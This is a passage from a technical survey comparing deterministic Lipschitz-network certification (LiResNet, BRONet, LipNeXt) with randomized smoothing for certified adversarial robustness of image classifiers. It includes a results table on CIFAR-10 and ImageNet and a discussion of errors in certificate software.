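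A large lead does not protect a prediction unless L is small. In an example by Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer network gave a CIFAR-10 image a lead of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 removed it. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image, which requires a lead of only 0.34. Smoothing uses the same argument but gets its small Lipschitz constant by averaging over noise.

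### Layers that preserve distances

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so researchers bound it by multiplying the layers' constants. To keep the product at 1 without shrinking the differences between images, they use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and preserve all distances.

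Training has to keep the matrices orthogonal. A penalty in the loss does this only approximately, but a formula can do it exactly. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ, so training can adjust θ freely. A third option is an optimizer that moves only between orthogonal matrices. Because ReLUs lose information by setting negative values to zero, these networks often sort pairs of values or take absolute values instead. The loss is designed to encourage a lead of at least √2 · ε for the correct class, where ε is the target radius.

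Attention, the central operation of transformers, doesn't fit this scheme because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies parts of the input by one another, so its slope grows with the input, like the slope of x². Researchers have built substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A smoothed classifier can use any transformer without modification.

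### From LiResNet to two billion parameters

In 2023, Kai Hu and colleagues published the first deterministic certificates for ImageNet. Their network, LiResNet, had 51 million parameters and certified 35.0% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. In 2025, BRONet, a network by Bo-Han Lai and colleagues that constructs orthogonal convolutions from reflections, certified 37.6% at the same radius, or 40.7% with extra training images from a diffusion model.

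Orthogonal convolutions are expensive. BRONet computes them with Fourier transforms and complex numbers, which don't benefit from the fast low-precision arithmetic of modern graphics cards. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, removed the convolutions. An image inside their network has a list of values, called channels, at each position. Each block does the following:

1. Multiply the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix.
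2. Move some channels by one position up, down, left or right.
3. Undo the first multiplication and apply a second orthogonal matrix.
4. Take the absolute value of some channels.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. Step 2 lets neighbouring positions influence each other, and without it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution acting on each channel separately preserves all distances only if it is a shift of this kind, possibly with a change of sign. (The proof assumes that the image wraps around at its edges.)

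The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes per pass through the ImageNet training set on eight H100 graphics cards, compared with 10.5 minutes for the 86-million-parameter BRONet. The largest LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, certified 41.2% of images at radius 36/255. With separate training, it certified 22.4% at radius 1.0, where LiResNet had reached 14.2%.

Further scaling will probably help on ImageNet. In tests on 400 of its classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, the limit is the amount of training data. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, while adding generated images raised it to 54.9%. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so further gains from adding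 data would soon require very large training sets.

### Smoothing and its rivals side by side

The table compares the strongest deterministic results with smoothing. Published radii rarely match, so some entries are bounds. An entry marked ≥ comes from a larger radius, so the true value is at least that high, and an entry marked ≤ comes from a smaller radius, so the true value is at most that high. The ℓ∞ figures for smoothing come from ℓ2 certificates, with the radius divided by √d. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 therefore requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, and 8/255 requires 1.74. A "run" is one pass through a network, and networks differ greatly in size. Accuracies are in per cent.

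| Setting | Method | Extra data | Clean | Certified | Cost to certify one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255** | LipNeXt, 256M parameters | none | 85.0 | 73.2 | 1 run |
| | LipNeXt, 512M parameters | generated | 92.7 | 81.7 | 1 run |
| | Smoothed diffusion classifier | none | 91.2 | ≥ 82.2 | 100 million runs |
| **CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5** | LipNeXt, 64M parameters | none | 81.5 | ≤ 45.9 | 1 run |
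| | LipNeXt, 512M parameters | generated | 92.7 | ≤ 55.8 | 1 run |
| | Smoothing, one-step denoising | photographs | 86.6 | 57.0 | 14 seconds |
| | Smoothed diffusion classifier | none | 91.2 | 70.7 | 100 million runs |
| **CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255** | AD-CERT | none | 79.2 | 65.1 | branch-and-bound |
| | CC-Dist | none | 81.6 | 64.4 | up to 600 seconds |
| | Smoothing, one-step denoising | photographs | 86.6 | ≥ 57.0 | 14 seconds |
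| | Smoothed diffusion classifier | none | 91.2 | ≥ 70.7 | 100 million runs |
| **CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255** | AD-CERT | none | 53.7 | 35.8 | branch-and-bound |
| | SortNet | none | 54.8 | 40.4 | 1 run |
| | Smoothing, CAT-RS training | none | 62.3 | ≤ 27.1 | 100,000 runs |
| **ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255** | BRONet | generated | 52.3 | 40.7 | 1 run |
| | LipNeXt, 2B parameters | none | 57.0 | 41.2 | 1 run |
| | Smoothing, 2019 | none | 67 | ≥ 49 | 110 seconds |
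| **ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0** | LipNeXt, 2B parameters | none | 41.0 | 22.4 | 1 run |
| | Smoothing, 2019 | none | 57 | 37 | 110 seconds |
| | Smoothing, one-step denoising | photographs | 74.4 | 52.4 | 10,000 runs |

The 14-second time comes from Sun and colleagues, who used an RTX 4090 and 10,000 noisy copies, while the 110-second time dates from 2019, with an older card and 100,000 copies. Many of the smoothing results, including the 2019 ImageNet results, come from about 500 test images, so their margin of error is about 4 points. All of the smoothing certificates also have some probability of being wrong.

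On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier from 2019, a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters, still certifies far more images at radius 1.0 than a deterministic network with two billion parameters. One-step denoising widens the lead to 30 points, though its classifier was trained on extra photographs.

How smoothing and deterministic certification compare on CIFAR-10 depends on the radius. At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt comes within a point of the diffusion classifier's lower limit, with one run instead of 100 million. At 0.5, smoothing is ahead even though LipNeXt's figures are for the easier radius of 0.42.

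The ℓ∞ results are more surprising, given the proofs that smoothing's ℓ∞ radii shrink in high dimensions. Deterministic methods win clearly at 8/255, but at 2/255 the diffusion classifier certifies at least five percentage points more than AD-CERT. Smoothing also does better against small ℓ∞ changes on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. CC-Dist certifies 14.1% of them against ℓ∞ changes of 1/255. Those changes have an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43, so a certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers them all. At that radius, the diffusion classifier certifies 38.3%, and a smoothed network with Jeong and Shin's consistency training certifies 31.5%. Smoothing is therefore weak against large ℓ∞ changes, but against small ones it can make up for its smaller radii by using better networks.

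### Errors in deterministic certificates

Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% failure probability makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, and that lowering it takes many more samples. The second point is mostly wrong, because a far lower failure probability only slightly reduces the certified radius for the same number of samples.

Deterministic certificates have no such probability, but the software that computes them can be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe how James Tobler and colleagues audited the published code for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, a model had certified robustness of 98.42% on MNIST at radius 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

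The power method, a common way to estimate how far a matrix can stretch its input, can make the certified radius too large. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small. Newer methods approach it from above, so stopping early is safe. Low-precision arithmetic is another risk, and Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt's guarantee depends on the arithmetic of its whole training process. A 32-block LipNeXt applies 96 orthogonal matrices in a row. If each stretched its input by 0.1%, the combined stretch would be a factor of 1.10, and a claimed radius of 1.0 would have a true value of 0.91.

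### Choosing and combining methods

Smoothing is the natural choice for large existing models, transformers, and classifiers that the user can only query. Cullen and colleagues note that its runs of the classifier are independent, so they can be split across many processors. But even a prediction without a certificate takes many runs, and the answer is estimated from random samples.

A Lipschitz network suits a system that must certify every input in real time, such as a vehicle's camera, if the changes are small and its lower accuracy is acceptable. It gives the same answer every time, and the certificate applies to the exact network the user runs. Certified training with branch-and-bound suits small images and larger ℓ∞ changes. Prediction takes one run, but certification can take minutes, so this method works best for checking a fixed set of inputs before deployment. An exact verifier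 can check a whole region of inputs at once for networks with only a few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex verified.

Some methods combine the two approaches. In 2021, Mark Müller and colleagues used a deterministically certified network to decide whether an accurate network or a robust one should classify each input. Sun and colleagues suggest the reverse, a smoothed classifier that chooses among several deterministic networks. The final radius would be the smaller of the two certified radii, as with their choice of σ. They have not tested this design, which would bring back the sampling and the failure probability.

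Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, by Lin and colleagues, also combines the two approaches but gives no guarantee. Exact smoothing, which exists for ℓ1 changes and for patches, is the most successful combination so far because it works with any base classifier and has no failure probability.
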